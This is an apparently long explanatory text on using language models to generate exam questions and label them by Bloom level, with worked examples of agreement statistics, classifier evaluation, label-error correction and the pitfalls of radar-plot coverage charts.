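The designer draws a solution graph before writing the stem. Each node is an intermediate result, and each arrow is an operation that leads from one result to the next. The prompt specifies at least four to six linked steps that combine ideas from different parts of the chapter.

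One corporate finance item, for example, is about a firm with convertible bonds, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. The solution graph runs as follows:

1. The firm's common shares are worth $300 million and the convertible bonds $200 million. With $100 million of preferred shares and $400 million of other liabilities, the firm's assets total $1,000 million.
2. After the exchange the bonds count as equity, so only the other liabilities of $400 million remain. They are 40% of assets.
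3. Of those liabilities, $200 million is financial debt. Equity is now $600 million, so financial debt is 200/(200 + 600), or 25%, of the firm's capital.

The designer writes the stem only after this. It gives the raw figures and asks for the two percentages. The distractors are meant to match plausible mistakes. For example, one wrong option is 60% and 50%, which is what someone gets if they still count the exchanged bonds as debt.

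Islam and colleagues adopted this order because questions the model wrote directly from a chapter often had only a superficial connection to it. A written solution also makes the item easier to check, since a checker can follow the steps instead of solving the problem. But a solution graph does not determine the item's Bloom level. The bond item has nine nodes, and its intended level is apply because each step uses a known definition or formula. Ten more steps of the same kind would make the item longer and probably harder, but its level would still be apply.

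A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, acts as the verifier and checks that the solution is sound and that exactly one option matches the result. The designer also edits the item to add missing information, cut unnecessary wording and remove references to the textbook. The verifier then makes a final check of the format, the answer options, the Bloom level and the remaining rules. If an item fails, the designer can try up to three times to repair it. The three final benchmarks contain 1,854 items in total and cost about $515 to produce.

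#### What the experts checked

Two human experts, one in machine learning and one in finance, checked the answers by solving a random sample of about a tenth of each benchmark. They found wrong answers or solutions in 3 of 100 machine learning items and in none of the 80 corporate finance or 22 personal finance items. Islam and colleagues compare these error rates with published estimates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU.

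The two zeros do not mean that the finance benchmarks are free of errors. If 12% of the personal finance items were wrong, a random sample of 22 would still contain no errors about 6% of the time. The experts also examined items that at least one of two strong models had answered incorrectly, where mistakes in the answer key are more likely, and found an error in 1 of the 26 personal finance items.

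The experts also rated difficulty, relevance, clarity and duplication, but not Bloom level. Within FLAME, only the verifier model checks the level. Its prompt defines each level and instructs it to accept an item only if the intended kind of thinking is essential to a correct solution, which is a better rule than looking for verbs. However, the prompt also includes the designer's target level, so the verifier has to confirm a label rather than choose one of six. A person asked to confirm that an item is an "evaluate" question may well agree, even if they would have labelled it "analyse" on their own.

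The verifier passed 96% to 98% of its checks on apply, analyse and evaluate items, and 80% on create items. Each verdict depends on three other criteria as well as the level, so a failed create item may have had a bad distractor or a formatting error. The figures are therefore not comparable to the 36% match rate in the engineering study. To find out how well FLAME controls the level, experts would have to label a sample of items without seeing the intended levels.

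### Checking the level and asking again

A model can correct an item if someone points out that it is at the wrong level. Mathematics educators tried this with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in 2024, and repeated the trial with newer versions in February 2026. They asked each chatbot for school exams on fractions and on angles in triangles, with questions at all six levels. If a question had a fault, they sent one more prompt pointing it out, for example by asking for a new question that suited the level.

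In 2024 the chatbots produced no suitable fractions questions at the evaluate or create levels after the first prompt, but they did after the second. By 2026 the results of the first prompt were better, although still weaker at the upper levels than at the lower ones. After the second prompt, all the fractions questions were at the requested level, and the chatbots did slightly less well on angles. These results depend on an expert reading every question and recognising the faulty ones. The chatbots also wrote mostly open-ended questions at the upper levels, which avoids the main difficulty of a multiple-choice exam.

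Programs can do the checking when the requirement is easy to measure. Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation*, argue that naming a Bloom level gives inconsistent control over how much reasoning an item needs. Instead, they specify features such as vocabulary level, passage length, sentence length and reasoning complexity. One model drafts the item, and a set of evaluators measures each feature and lists the violations. A planning model turns the list into instructions for another model, which revises the item. The cycle repeats until the item meets every requirement or the maximum number of rounds is reached.

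With this loop, 92% of the items met all their requirements. Prompts that listed the same requirements but allowed only one attempt did significantly worse, even with GPT-5. An exam maker could add a Bloom level to the requirements, but the loop is limited by the accuracy of its evaluators. Assigning a Bloom level takes judgement, unlike counting the words in a sentence, which a program can do exactly. If the evaluator mistakes recall for analysis, the loop will stop and accept a recall question as an analysis question.

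Poor feedback can make a question worse. Tourigny and colleagues compared two ways of revising their engineering questions. In one, the model wrote a critique and then followed it. In the other, the prompt told the model to fix any flaws without writing a separate critique. With the critiques, quality rose and fell from round to round, possibly because the model was repairing flaws that did not exist. Revising without them improved the questions more, mostly in the first two rounds. Hwang and colleagues' editing model misjudged features such as sentence length and confused the planner, so they stopped it from sending its own assessments.

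### Repairing a question that missed its level

One fault that often hides a recall question is a higher-level verb, such as "analyse" or "evaluate", in front of a request for a fact. Prompts that list verbs for each level make this more likely, because a model can follow the list without changing what the student has to do. Wang and colleagues suggest that models also rely on such verbs when they classify questions. If so, an automatic check may miss the fault.

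The other is a long scenario that the answer does not need. It can make a question appear to test application when the last sentence asks for a definition. The scenario alone does not determine the question's level, and Chen and colleagues write four variants of each of their scenarios at different levels.

The item below has both faults. It is meant to test the analyse level, and it uses the bread passage from the start, which states that salt slows yeast.

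| Version | Item |
|---|---|
| Before | Maria runs a small bakery in a mountain village. On Tuesday she opened a new packet of yeast and used twice her usual amount of salt, and her loaves rose much less than on Monday. Analyse the problem: what effect does salt have on yeast? (a) It slows it down. (b) It speeds it up. (c) It turns it into sugar. (d) It has no effect. Answer: a |
| After | On Tuesday Maria opened a new packet of yeast and used twice her usual amount of salt, and her loaves rose much less than on Monday. She then made three test doughs that differed only in yeast and salt, and left them at 35 °C for an hour. With the old yeast and the usual salt, the dough grew by 100%. With the old yeast and twice the salt, it grew by 90%. With the new yeast and the usual salt, it grew by 10%. What mainly explains Tuesday's loaves? (a) The extra salt (b) The new packet of yeast (c) Both changes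 about equally (d) Neither change. Answer: b |

The fault in the first version is easy to find by covering everything except the final question. "What effect does salt have on yeast?" still makes sense, and a student who remembers the passage can answer it, so Maria's bakery and the word "analyse" add only reading time.

The second version drops the verb and the village, and the student needs the rest of the scenario to answer it. The student has to compare the first dough with each of the others to separate the effect of the salt from that of the yeast. A student who only remembers that salt slows yeast will now probably choose (a), a distractor.

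An exam maker who needs more recall items could instead cut the first version down to its final question and count it as "remember". Counting the uncut version as "analyse" would add an item to that level of the coverage profile that does not test analysis.

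## Labelling each question with its level

The first version of the question about Maria's bakery counts as analysis if the labeller goes by the verb "analyse", and as recall if the labeller works out how a student would answer it. A coverage profile adds up hundreds of such decisions. Exam makers label questions using keyword lists, human experts, classifiers trained on questions with known levels, general-purpose language models, or rules that check a question's structure.

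### Keyword lists

A keyword list gives typical verbs for each level, and a program labels each question by searching it for them. This takes very little computation and gives the same result every time, and anyone can see which keywords led to a label. Guinet and colleagues labelled their exams this way. They published a table with keywords and an example question for each level, but their program used a longer version of the list.

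Some keywords appear under two levels. "Test" belongs to both analyse and evaluate, "implement" to both apply and create, and "illustrate" to both understand and apply. The program could also give one item several labels, so the shares at the six levels can add up to more than 100%.

The published examples are a simple test of the published keywords. The table below lists the keywords that occur in each example, including other forms of the same verb, such as "named" for "name".

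| Level of the example | What the example asks | Keywords in it | Levels of those keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Why a settlement agreement named the chip maker AMD | named | Remember |
| Understand | Which statement describes two terms in a result from physics | creates, describes | Understand, create |
| Apply | Which scaling action cuts a database's costs with minimal downtime | choose | Evaluate |
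| Analyse | Why an engineer cannot add tags to a cloud service | managing, using, created, task | Apply, analyse, create |
| Evaluate | Which activity contributed most to the net cash AAR Corp got from investing activities in 2015 | none | None |
| Create | What to do when a program cannot find a module | developing, using, use, try, find, resolve | Understand, apply, analyse, create |

Only the remember example gets its own level and no other, and only by luck. The matching word, "named", describes what the agreement did to AMD, while the test taker has to give a reason. The count leaves out the phrase "which of the following". A program that reduced "following" to "follow", a keyword for apply, would label most multiple-choice questions as apply.

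Some of the examples are doubtful even without the keywords. A test taker who has AAR Corp's filing only has to look up which activity contributed the most cash. The example for the "create" level asks the test taker to pick the fix for an error from a list.

Verb lists work better for learning objectives than for exam questions. The verb in a learning objective describes what the student will do, but many of the verbs in an exam question describe the scenario, and a multiple-choice stem often has no instruction verb.

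Even for learning objectives, verb lists contradict each other. Stanny (2016), in *Reevaluating Bloom's Taxonomy*, compared the top 30 verb lists from a web search. Of the 433 different verbs, 197 appeared under more than one level, and "choose", "relate" and "select" appeared under all six. No verb had the same level on all 30 lists. Stanny then kept only the verbs that appeared under the same level on at least ten lists. That left 104 verbs, a fifth of which still appeared under two or three levels.

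A better list would not solve this, because the level also depends on what follows the verb. Stanny gives the example of "recognize". Recognising the definition of a technical term is a low-level task, but recognising a professional situation that creates a conflict of interest is a high-level one.

### Human experts

People often disagree about a question's level, even though they can read the whole question, solve it and consult the course materials before they choose. For *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), two experts in the learning sciences labelled 207 university exam questions and chose the same level for 51% of them. They were at most one level apart on 84%, but random labels would be that close 44% of the time.

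One multiple-choice question from that study asks when JOS, a small operating system for teaching, acquires its "big kernel lock". A labeller could put it at remember, because the lecture covered the cases, or at understand, because some of the wrong options test how well the student has grasped the topic. If the lecture notes list the cases in the same words as the options, it is a remember question.

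Teachers agreed even less in *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context*. Three teachers labelled 300 generated physics questions for secondary schools, and a fourth independently labelled 90 of them. The fourth teacher's label matched the original label only 36.5% of the time.

#### Correcting for chance agreement

Percentages like these are hard to compare, because two people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

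kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two labellers would agree if each assigned levels to questions at random, using each level as often as they actually did. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they agreed on every question.

Suppose two teachers sort 100 items into higher-order (here analyse, evaluate and create) and lower (remember, understand and apply):

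| | Teacher B: higher-order | Teacher B: lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A: higher-order | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Teacher A: lower | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The two teachers agreed on 82 of the 100 items. By chance, both would choose higher-order for 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% of the items and lower-order for 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4%, for a total chance agreement of 66.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.668)/(1 − 0.668), or 0.46. Most of the agreement was on lower-order items. Of the 30 items that at least one teacher called higher-order, both teachers chose that label for only 12.

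If both experts had used all six levels equally often, 51% agreement on the engineering exam questions would give a kappa of about 0.41, and 36.5% agreement on the physics questions would give about 0.24. The physics study reports 0.38, but that is a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all items fall into one category. The physics teachers agreed 74% of the time on whether a student could answer a question at all, yet kappa was only 0.11. Both said yes so often that chance would have produced about 71% agreement. The same problem can occur with an exam of mostly recall questions, so it helps to publish the full table of the two labellers' choices along with kappa.

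#### Raising agreement

Labellers can agree more often after discussing some questions together. *Assessing the quality of a student-generated question repository* (2013) reports that agreement between student and expert raters in the team's physics education projects typically started above 70% and rose above 90% after they had discussed a first set of questions. Discussion gives labellers a shared convention, which makes their labels consistent but not necessarily right. For example, two people who both label by the verb will agree that Maria's first question is analysis.

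### Classifiers trained on labelled questions

A trained classifier uses questions that people have already labelled to learn which words and phrases go with each level. Some are simple statistical models, such as support vector machines, which learn weights for individual words. Others are small language models, such as BERT, that researchers train further on the labelled questions.

Reported accuracy is often high. Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025), in *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy*, used 600 labelled sentences, 100 for each level, and held back a fifth of them for testing. A support vector machine got 75% of the levels right, and 94% when they added training sentences made by swapping words for synonyms. This gain is surprisingly large because the new sentences added only about 10% to the data in most of the experiments.

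High accuracy can also come from the way a dataset gets its labels. In *Assessing AI-Generated Questions' Alignment with Cognitive Frameworks in Educational Assessment*, Yaacoub, Da-Rugna and Assaghir (2025) worked on a quiz generator for the teaching platform Moodle. They had a Google model write 3,691 computer science questions and labelled each with the level they had requested. Experts checked only a sample. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, predicted the label correctly for 91% of the questions in its validation set. It did best on knowledge (the 1956 name for remember) and worst on analysis and synthesis.

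But the prompts had specified typical verbs for each level, such as "define" for knowledge and "critique" for evaluation. A classifier can score well by learning those verbs, so the 91% mainly measures how well it identifies which prompt produced a question. If the prompt requested an analysis question but the generator produced a recall question, the classifier gets credit for labelling it analysis.

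In the same study, a simple model given only four measures of the text, including its length and reading difficulty, labelled about 60% of questions correctly, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six levels. Questions written for higher levels tended to be longer, so a classifier can learn to treat length as a sign of complexity. It would then give a recall question too high a level because of added details such as Maria's village and her new packet of yeast.

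The best test of a classifier uses questions from a source it wasn't trained on. In *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026) gathered five collections totalling 4,179 questions. They trained a support vector machine and a BERT model on one collection at a time, then tested each on held-back questions from that collection and on the other four collections.

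Faraji and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of questions assigned to a level that belong there, and recall is the share of questions at that level that the classifier finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They averaged it over the levels, giving more weight to levels with more questions.

The support vector machine's score fell from an average of 0.76 on the collection it was trained on to 0.51 on the others, and BERT's fell from 0.83 to 0.55. A classifier therefore learns many things specific to one collection, such as a teacher's phrasing or a teacher's view of where the Understand level ends. A classifier with a published accuracy of 90% will probably do considerably worse on a new exam.

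### Language models

A general-purpose language model needs no labelled training set. The exam maker gives it the question and the six levels, perhaps with definitions and examples, and asks it to choose a level. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, four small or older models that saw no examples labelled 42% to 73% of the questions correctly.

Faraji and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the same five collections as their classifiers. The table gives the average F1 scores.

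| Labeller | Questions from its own collection | Questions from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| BERT | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5, no examples | | 0.74 |
| GPT-5, with examples and verbs chosen by experts | 0.81 | |

For a new exam, the last column gives the fairest comparison, because no labeller had examples from the collection. GPT-5 is clearly ahead there. The 0.81 comes from prompts with up to ten examples per level from the collection under test, along with its typical verbs. GPT-5 classified every question in each collection, so the prompts may have included some of the test questions with their answers. In the smallest collection, ten examples per level would be 60 of the 126 questions.

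Adding the verbs to the examples improved GPT-5's scores on four of the five collections. This suggests that the people who labelled those collections also relied on verbs. The scores are therefore harder to interpret, because a model can agree with a teacher's labels by making the same mistake. GPT-5 also received only the question, so it had no information about what the class had already learned.

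Different models can judge the same question differently. An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, had Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5-nano rate about 1,000 maths questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test. One criterion was how far a question made the student do the kind of thinking it was meant to test. Gemini gave the questions an average of 4.73 out of 5 on this criterion, and GPT-5-nano gave them 3.64. An recommends reporting the model, the prompt and the scoring procedure with the results.

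In the same project, a labelling error could spread to later steps. Another Gemini model assigned each SAT question a Bloom level while converting the files to text. A generator then used those levels as targets for new questions, and two judges rated how well the questions matched them. If the first model labelled an "apply" question as "analysis", the generator received the wrong target, and the judges rated the new question against the same wrong level.

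### Rules that check an item's structure

CogBench, a 2026 benchmark for question generators, uses 28 fixed rules instead of a model judge. Four rules apply to every question, and each of Bloom's six levels has four more. CogBench's developers argue that using one model to judge another is circular, that the verdict can change from run to run, and that people often agree on less than half of Bloom labels.

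For a remember question, the reference answer must have at most 20 words, and at least 60% of them must appear in the source passage. An analyse question must involve at least two key concepts and contain a word that relates them, such as "between" or "differ". Its answer must cover all the concepts in the question. A create question's answer must be longer than 50 words and must not follow from the passage. Three of the rules use a small language model with a fixed threshold to check whether one text follows from or contradicts another. The rest count or match words.

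Some of these rules come closer to Bloom's definitions than a verb list does. One rule for the apply level checks that the question's scenario doesn't follow from the passage, which is a reasonable test of whether the scenario is new. The remember rule about answer words would help label Maria's first question, because its answer, "it slows it down", appears almost word for word in the bread passage.

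But recall questions can also pass the rules for a higher level. For example, "What is the relationship between salt and yeast in bread dough?", with the answer "In bread dough, salt slows yeast down", only tests recall if the passage states the answer. It would still pass all the analyse rules, because the question uses a phrase on CogBench's list for analyse, names several concepts and contains "between", and the answer covers the concepts.

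CogBench also tries to measure how much a generator depends on the verbs typical of each level. In its adversarial mode, a model has to write an analyse question using remember verbs such as "name" and "list", and the question must still pass the other analyse rules. The main score is the drop in the pass rate from the normal mode. If a model passes 85% of the time normally and 25% with the misleading verbs, its score is 60 points.

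The developers took a large gap to mean that the model had relied on keywords. It could also mean that the model handled two conflicting instructions poorly, or that it avoided words that the remaining rules require. "Compare", for example, is both a typical verb for the analyse level and one of the words that count as relating two concepts.

CogBench checks whether a question fits the level its generator was asked for. To label an exam, a reviewer could run every item through the rules for all six levels and then read the items that pass the rules for more than one level. The rules for the create level would need changing for multiple-choice questions, whose answers rarely exceed 50 words.

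### How label errors change the profile

Even a fairly accurate labeller can badly distort a coverage profile when one group of items is rare. Suppose 10% of an exam's items are truly higher-order (analyse, evaluate and create), and the labeller is right about 80% of these items and 80% of the others. It then wrongly labels 20% of the lower-order items as higher-order.

In an exam with 10 higher-order items out of 100, the labeller correctly identifies 8 of the 10. It also mislabels 18 of the other 90 as higher-order, so the profile shows 26% higher-order items instead of 10%. More than two thirds of the items labelled higher-order are mislabelled. An exam maker with a target of 25% would wrongly think the exam had met it.

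In general, the share that the profile shows is

observed share = 0.80 × true share + 0.20 × (1 − true share)

An exam with no higher-order items would therefore show 20%. Measured differences between exams also shrink. If a second exam has 30% higher-order items, its profile shows 38%, so a real difference of 20 points appears as 12.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true share:

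true share = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10

This corrects the total but doesn't identify the 18 wrongly promoted items. It also assumes that the labeller's error rates are the same on this exam as on the items used to measure them, and that the reference labels for those items were correct.

Small mistakes in the rates can change the corrected share a lot. The share is 17% if the labeller actually promotes 15% of the lower items, but only 2% if it promotes 25%.

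### A labelling protocol

Labellers need written rules before they start. The rules should state what the class has already learned, or what a model taking the exam will be given. They should also include the 1956 committee's advice to solve each item and label it by the most complex process involved, and tell labellers to ignore the verb in the stem. A few borderline items with agreed labels will help, especially for choosing between "understand" and "apply" and between "apply" and "analyse".

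Two people then label the same random sample of items without seeing the intended levels or each other's choices. They calculate their agreement before discussing the differences. If it is poor, they revise the rules and try again on new items, since agreement on items they have already discussed is weak evidence that the rules work. When they are consistent enough, they settle the remaining disagreements and use the agreed labels as the reference for checking a program.

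The confusion table below compares the program's labels with that reference for an invented sample of 200 items, using the same error rates as the calculation above.

| People's agreed label | Program: remember | Program: understand | Program: apply | Program: higher-order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 66 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| Understand | 6 | 36 | 4 | 14 | 60 |
| Apply | 0 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 40 |
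| Higher-order | 0 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 52 | 24 | 52 | 200 |

The program promotes 36 of the 180 lower items, or 20%, but the rate is 5% for remember items and 45% for apply items. The exam maker should therefore start with the boundary between apply and analyse, for instance by adding examples to the program's prompt.

The table also shows when the correction fails. If another exam had 10% higher-order items and the rest were all remember items, the program would promote only 5% of the remember items, and the profile would show 12.5% higher-order items. Correcting with the overall rate of 20% would give an estimated true share of −12.5%, which is impossible. The correction needs either an exam with a similar mix of lower levels or a separate error rate for each level.

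The human labels give a simpler estimate for the sampled exam. People labelled 20 of the 200 sampled items as higher-order, or 10%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The program is still useful for finding items that need a second look, and for later exams of the same kind.

If a language model labels the questions, it should be a different model from the generator, because a model may mislabel questions based on the verbs it chose when writing them. The labelling prompt should leave out the intended level. The two models can still share biases, so people should check a new sample whenever the generator, the labeller or the prompt changes.

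## Plotting coverage and reading the plot

Once every item has a label, the coverage profile is six numbers, one for each level. A radar plot marks each number on its own spoke and joins the marks into a polygon. Readers can quickly see which levels the exam favours. They also notice the polygon's size, but that depends partly on choices unrelated to the exam.

### Drawing the plot

*On Defining Chart Types Boundaries* (2026) defines a radar chart by its axes: at least three, equally spaced, with a common origin. Six Bloom levels give six spokes, 60° apart. Suppose an exam has 200 items with the assigned levels in the table below. To plot them by hand:

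1. Divide each count by 200 to get the share of items at that level.
2. Draw six spokes from a centre point, with remember at the top and the other levels clockwise in Bloom's order.
3. Choose one scale for all six spokes, starting at zero in the centre. Here 1 cm stands for 5% of the items.
4. Mark each share on its spoke and join neighbouring marks with straight lines.

| Bloom level | Items | Share | Direction of spoke | Distance of mark from centre |
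|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 60 | 30% | 0° (top) | 6 cm |
| Understand | 40 | 20% | 60° | 4 cm |
| Apply | 40 | 20% | 120° | 4 cm |
| Analyse | 30 | 15% | 180° (bottom) | 3 cm |
| Evaluate | 20 | 10% | 240° | 2 cm |
| Create | 10 | 5% | 300° | 1 cm |

The polygon extends furthest at the top and on the right, and almost touches the centre on the "create" spoke at the upper left. A second outline on the same spokes can show the target distribution. If the target is equal shares for all six levels, each mark is 3.3 cm from the centre and the outline is a regular hexagon. The exam's polygon extends beyond this hexagon at "remember", "understand" and "apply", and falls inside it at the other three levels.

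Only the six marks represent data, not the lines connecting them or the angles between the spokes. The circle also puts create next to remember, although they are at opposite ends of the taxonomy.

### Shares and accuracy

A radar plot with the same six spokes can show how well a test taker did at each level. It looks just like a coverage plot, so a reader who skips the caption can easily mistake one for the other. Suppose a student takes the 200-item exam and gets these results:

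| Bloom level | Share of items | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 30% | 54 of 60 | 90% |
| Understand | 20% | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Apply | 20% | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Analyse | 15% | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Evaluate | 10% | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Create | 5% | 5 of 10 | 50% |

In both plots, the spokes are longest at remember and get shorter towards create. In the coverage plot, the short create spoke means that the exam has few create items, which its maker can fix by writing more. In the accuracy plot, it means that the student got half of the create items wrong, and writing more of them is unlikely to change that.

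The shares must add up to 100%, so one spoke can grow only if another shrinks. Accuracy on one spoke doesn't limit accuracy on the others, so a strong student could reach the rim on all six. *On Defining Chart Types Boundaries* describes each axis of a radar chart as an independent attribute, which suits accuracy better than shares.

Coverage also affects the overall score. This student got 151 of the 200 items right, or 75.5%. If the exam had an equal share of items at each level, the same accuracy at each level would give a score of about 68%. Someone comparing total scores from two exams therefore needs both the share of items and the accuracy at each level.

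Published charts can be misread in the same way. Guinet and colleagues open their paper on generated exams with a circular chart that shows the accuracy of different systems, with Amazon's cloud services as its categories. The Bloom levels appear later, in a line chart of how much information the items at each level give about test takers of different ability. Neither chart shows what share of the exam each level makes up.

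### Why the polygon's area misleads

A large polygon looks like good coverage. To see why it need not be, divide the polygon into six triangles that meet at the centre. Each triangle has two neighbouring spokes as sides and an angle of 60° between them, so its area is half the product of the two values times the sine of 60°. Adding the triangles gives

area = 0.433 × (sum of the products of neighbouring values)

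For the 200-item exam, the sum is

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.165

The products depend on which levels are neighbours. If the spokes are in the order remember, create, understand, analyse, apply, evaluate, the large shares have small neighbours and the sum falls to 0.135. If the order is remember, understand, analyse, create, evaluate, apply, the large shares are next to each other and the sum rises to 0.1825. The second polygon has 35% more area than the first for the same exam.

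*Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025), which compares ways of evaluating anonymised data, also attributes the fault to the way each variable's visual weight depends on its neighbours' values as well as its own. *OrigamiPlot* (2024) warns that readers easily read the area as an overall score.

Bloom's levels have a natural order, and keeping the spokes in that order makes two plots comparable, but it doesn't make the area a measure of coverage. If half of an exam's items are at remember and half at understand, the products of neighbouring shares sum to 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. For an exam with even shares, the sum is 0.167, so the exam that leaves out four levels gets a polygon 50% larger. If the understand items were at apply instead, the area would be zero, because remember and apply aren't neighbours.

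*OrigamiPlot* adds an extra spoke between each pair of neighbours, puts a mark at the same fixed distance on every extra spoke, and joins all the marks in turn. Each value then has two constant neighbours, so the area no longer depends on the order of the levels. For accuracy by level, the area is proportional to the average accuracy over the six levels, which is a sensible summary. The area is useless for a coverage profile, though, because it is proportional to the sum of the shares, which is 100% for every exam.

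*More Issues with the Use of Radar Plots for Constructing Composite Indicators* argues against using the polygon's area as a single score. This seems right for coverage plots. Leaving the polygon unfilled helps, since shading draws attention to the area.

### Scales, overlaps and items with several labels

The choice of scale can make the same exam look well covered or nearly empty. If the rim stands for 30%, the 200-item exam's polygon reaches the rim at remember. If the rim stands for 100%, the polygon is less than a third as wide. A nonzero centre is worse because it changes the proportions. If the centre stands for 5%, create disappears into it, and remember looks five times as long as evaluate though its share is three times as large.

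A polygon's area exaggerates differences in size even when the scale starts at zero. If a 400-item bank and a 200-item bank have the same shares, plotting counts makes the larger bank's spokes twice as long and its polygon four times as large. *Visualising high-dimensional state spaces with "Tuple Plots"* (2019) lists this emphasis on large values as a disadvantage of radial plots. Plotting shares instead of counts avoids it when the exams differ in length.

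Some radar plots give each spoke its own scale, from the lowest value in the comparison to the highest. This helps when the spokes have different units, as in *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*. With only two exams, however, every spoke where they differ shows the lower value at the centre and the higher value on the rim. An exam with 5% create items would seem to have none, and one with 6% as many as possible.

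Another option is to divide each share by its target, so that an exam that meets its target gives a regular hexagon. However, this magnifies errors at levels with small targets. The target for the baking course was 30% apply and 5% evaluate, and the 200-item exam has 20 apply items too few and 10 evaluate items too many. On the divided scale, apply falls a third short of its target while evaluate reaches twice its target, so the smaller error looks larger.

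Two outlines on one radar chart are usually readable, especially if one is a plain hexagon for the target, but comparing several exams is harder. Nightingale's *The Stellar Chart*, an article on alternatives to radar charts, notes that overlapping semitransparent polygons often become too crowded to read. It suggests a bar chart, or a row of small plots with the same scale and order of categories. The even number of spokes also places each category opposite another, and Significance's *Off the radar* notes that readers may focus on the contrast between opposite categories. In Bloom's order these pairs are remember and analyse, understand and evaluate, and apply and create, none of which has any special meaning.

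Items with several labels need a counting rule before anyone draws the plot. Suppose the labeller marks all 30 analyse items in the example as understand too. There are now 230 labels for 200 items, and the share of analyse depends on the rule:

| Counting rule | Understand | Analyse | Sum over all six levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label, divide by items | 35% | 15% | 115% |
| Count every label, divide by labels | 30% | 13% | 100% |
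| Give half an item to each of the two levels | 27.5% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Count only the higher level | 20% | 15% | 100% |

The last rule comes from the 1956 committee. The caption should state which rule the exam maker used, because readers can't tell from the polygon alone.

### Whether people read circles as well as bars

A bar chart could show the same six shares, and experiments with circular charts mostly favour bars. *A Comparison of Radial and Linear Charts for Visualizing Daily Patterns* (Waldner, Diehl and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 92 people recruited online read charts of traffic accidents by hour of the day. Each person used both bar charts and rose charts, in which the bars point outwards from a circle. Some people saw the whole day in one chart, while others saw it split into two 12-hour charts.

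Ordinary bars did better than a circular chart even for the hours of the day, which should suit a circle because they repeat and people learn to read clocks as children. The table gives the average times for correct answers.

| Task | Ordinary bars | Bars around a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bar for a given hour | 5.2 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| Find the highest bar | 3.9 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
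| Compare two marked bars | 7.3 seconds | 8.6 seconds |

Participants also had to read a value from the chart, and their error rate ranged from 14% with the single bar chart to 41% with the two clock-like circles. Most errors with the circles were blank or non-numeric entries, so the gap is partly due to people who gave no usable answer. After a ten-second look without instructions, participants reported an average of 1.5 observations from the bars and 1.2 from the circles. They also rated the bars 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale. Finding the highest bar was the easiest task, and everyone got it right in both layouts when a single chart covered the whole day. A reader of a coverage plot can probably find the most common level in either layout.

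Bloom's levels suit a circular layout less well than the hours of the day do, because nothing comes after create. But Waldner and colleagues tested rose charts, which have separate bars and no connecting lines, so they did not test the polygon of a radar graph. *The Impact of Individual Differences on Visualization Effectiveness and Gaze Behaviour* (Toker, 2013) compared bar graphs with radar graphs and measured perceptual speed, using a test in which people look along a row for the item that matches a given one. People with low perceptual speed took even longer when the task used a radar graph. A radar graph that an expert reads easily may therefore slow down some of its audience.

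*Measuring Effects of Spatial Visualization and Domain on Visualization Task Performance* (2022) also found a disadvantage for circular layouts among people from three fields. In each group, accuracy was 7.5% to 13.7% lower with circular charts than with straight ones, and answers took 5 to 6 seconds longer. The lack of a shared baseline is likely one reason. Some participants in *It's a Wrap! Visualisations that Wrap Around Cylindrical, Toroidal, or Spherical Topologies* (2022) said they turned their heads to read the circular charts, and one found bar charts easier because all the bars start at the same level. On a radar plot, the six values run in six directions, so readers can't compare them along a common line.

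In *Uncovering Strengths and Weaknesses of Radial Visualizations*, Diehl, Beck and Burch showed 674 people a grid with one or three coloured cells for a second, then asked them to click on the position of a cell that had lost its colour. The grid was either rectangular or a circle cut into rings and sectors. People found the right cell 60% of the time with the rectangle and 55% with the circle, and correct answers took about 1.4 seconds with the rectangle and 1.7 with the circle. But when only one cell was coloured, they were more accurate with the circle. Their accuracy with the circle was also slightly higher in the second half of the experiment, so part of its disadvantage may be unfamiliarity. Remembering a position is only one part of reading a chart, and a coverage plot has six values to compare.

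The better argument for the radar plot is that its shapes are easy to compare. *Visualising high-dimensional state spaces with "Tuple Plots"* makes this point and adds that no category gets undue prominence by coming first or last. CDC's *Radar Charts*, a guide from the US public health agency, recommends them for showing profiles of strengths and weaknesses when all the measures share a scale. A coverage profile has a common scale and only six spokes, so a radar plot suits it fairly well. Someone scanning small plots of 20 generated exams could quickly pick out the ones that bulge towards remember.

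A bar chart with a target line on each bar is better than a radar plot for deciding how many items to add at each level. An exam maker who prefers the radar plot should print the counts beside it.

### Numbers to print beside the plot

A single number makes it easier to compare many exams, or one exam before and after someone removes weak items. Several such numbers are in use, and they measure different things.

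Normalised entropy measures how evenly the items are spread over the six levels:

normalised entropy = −(sum of share × ln share) / ln 6

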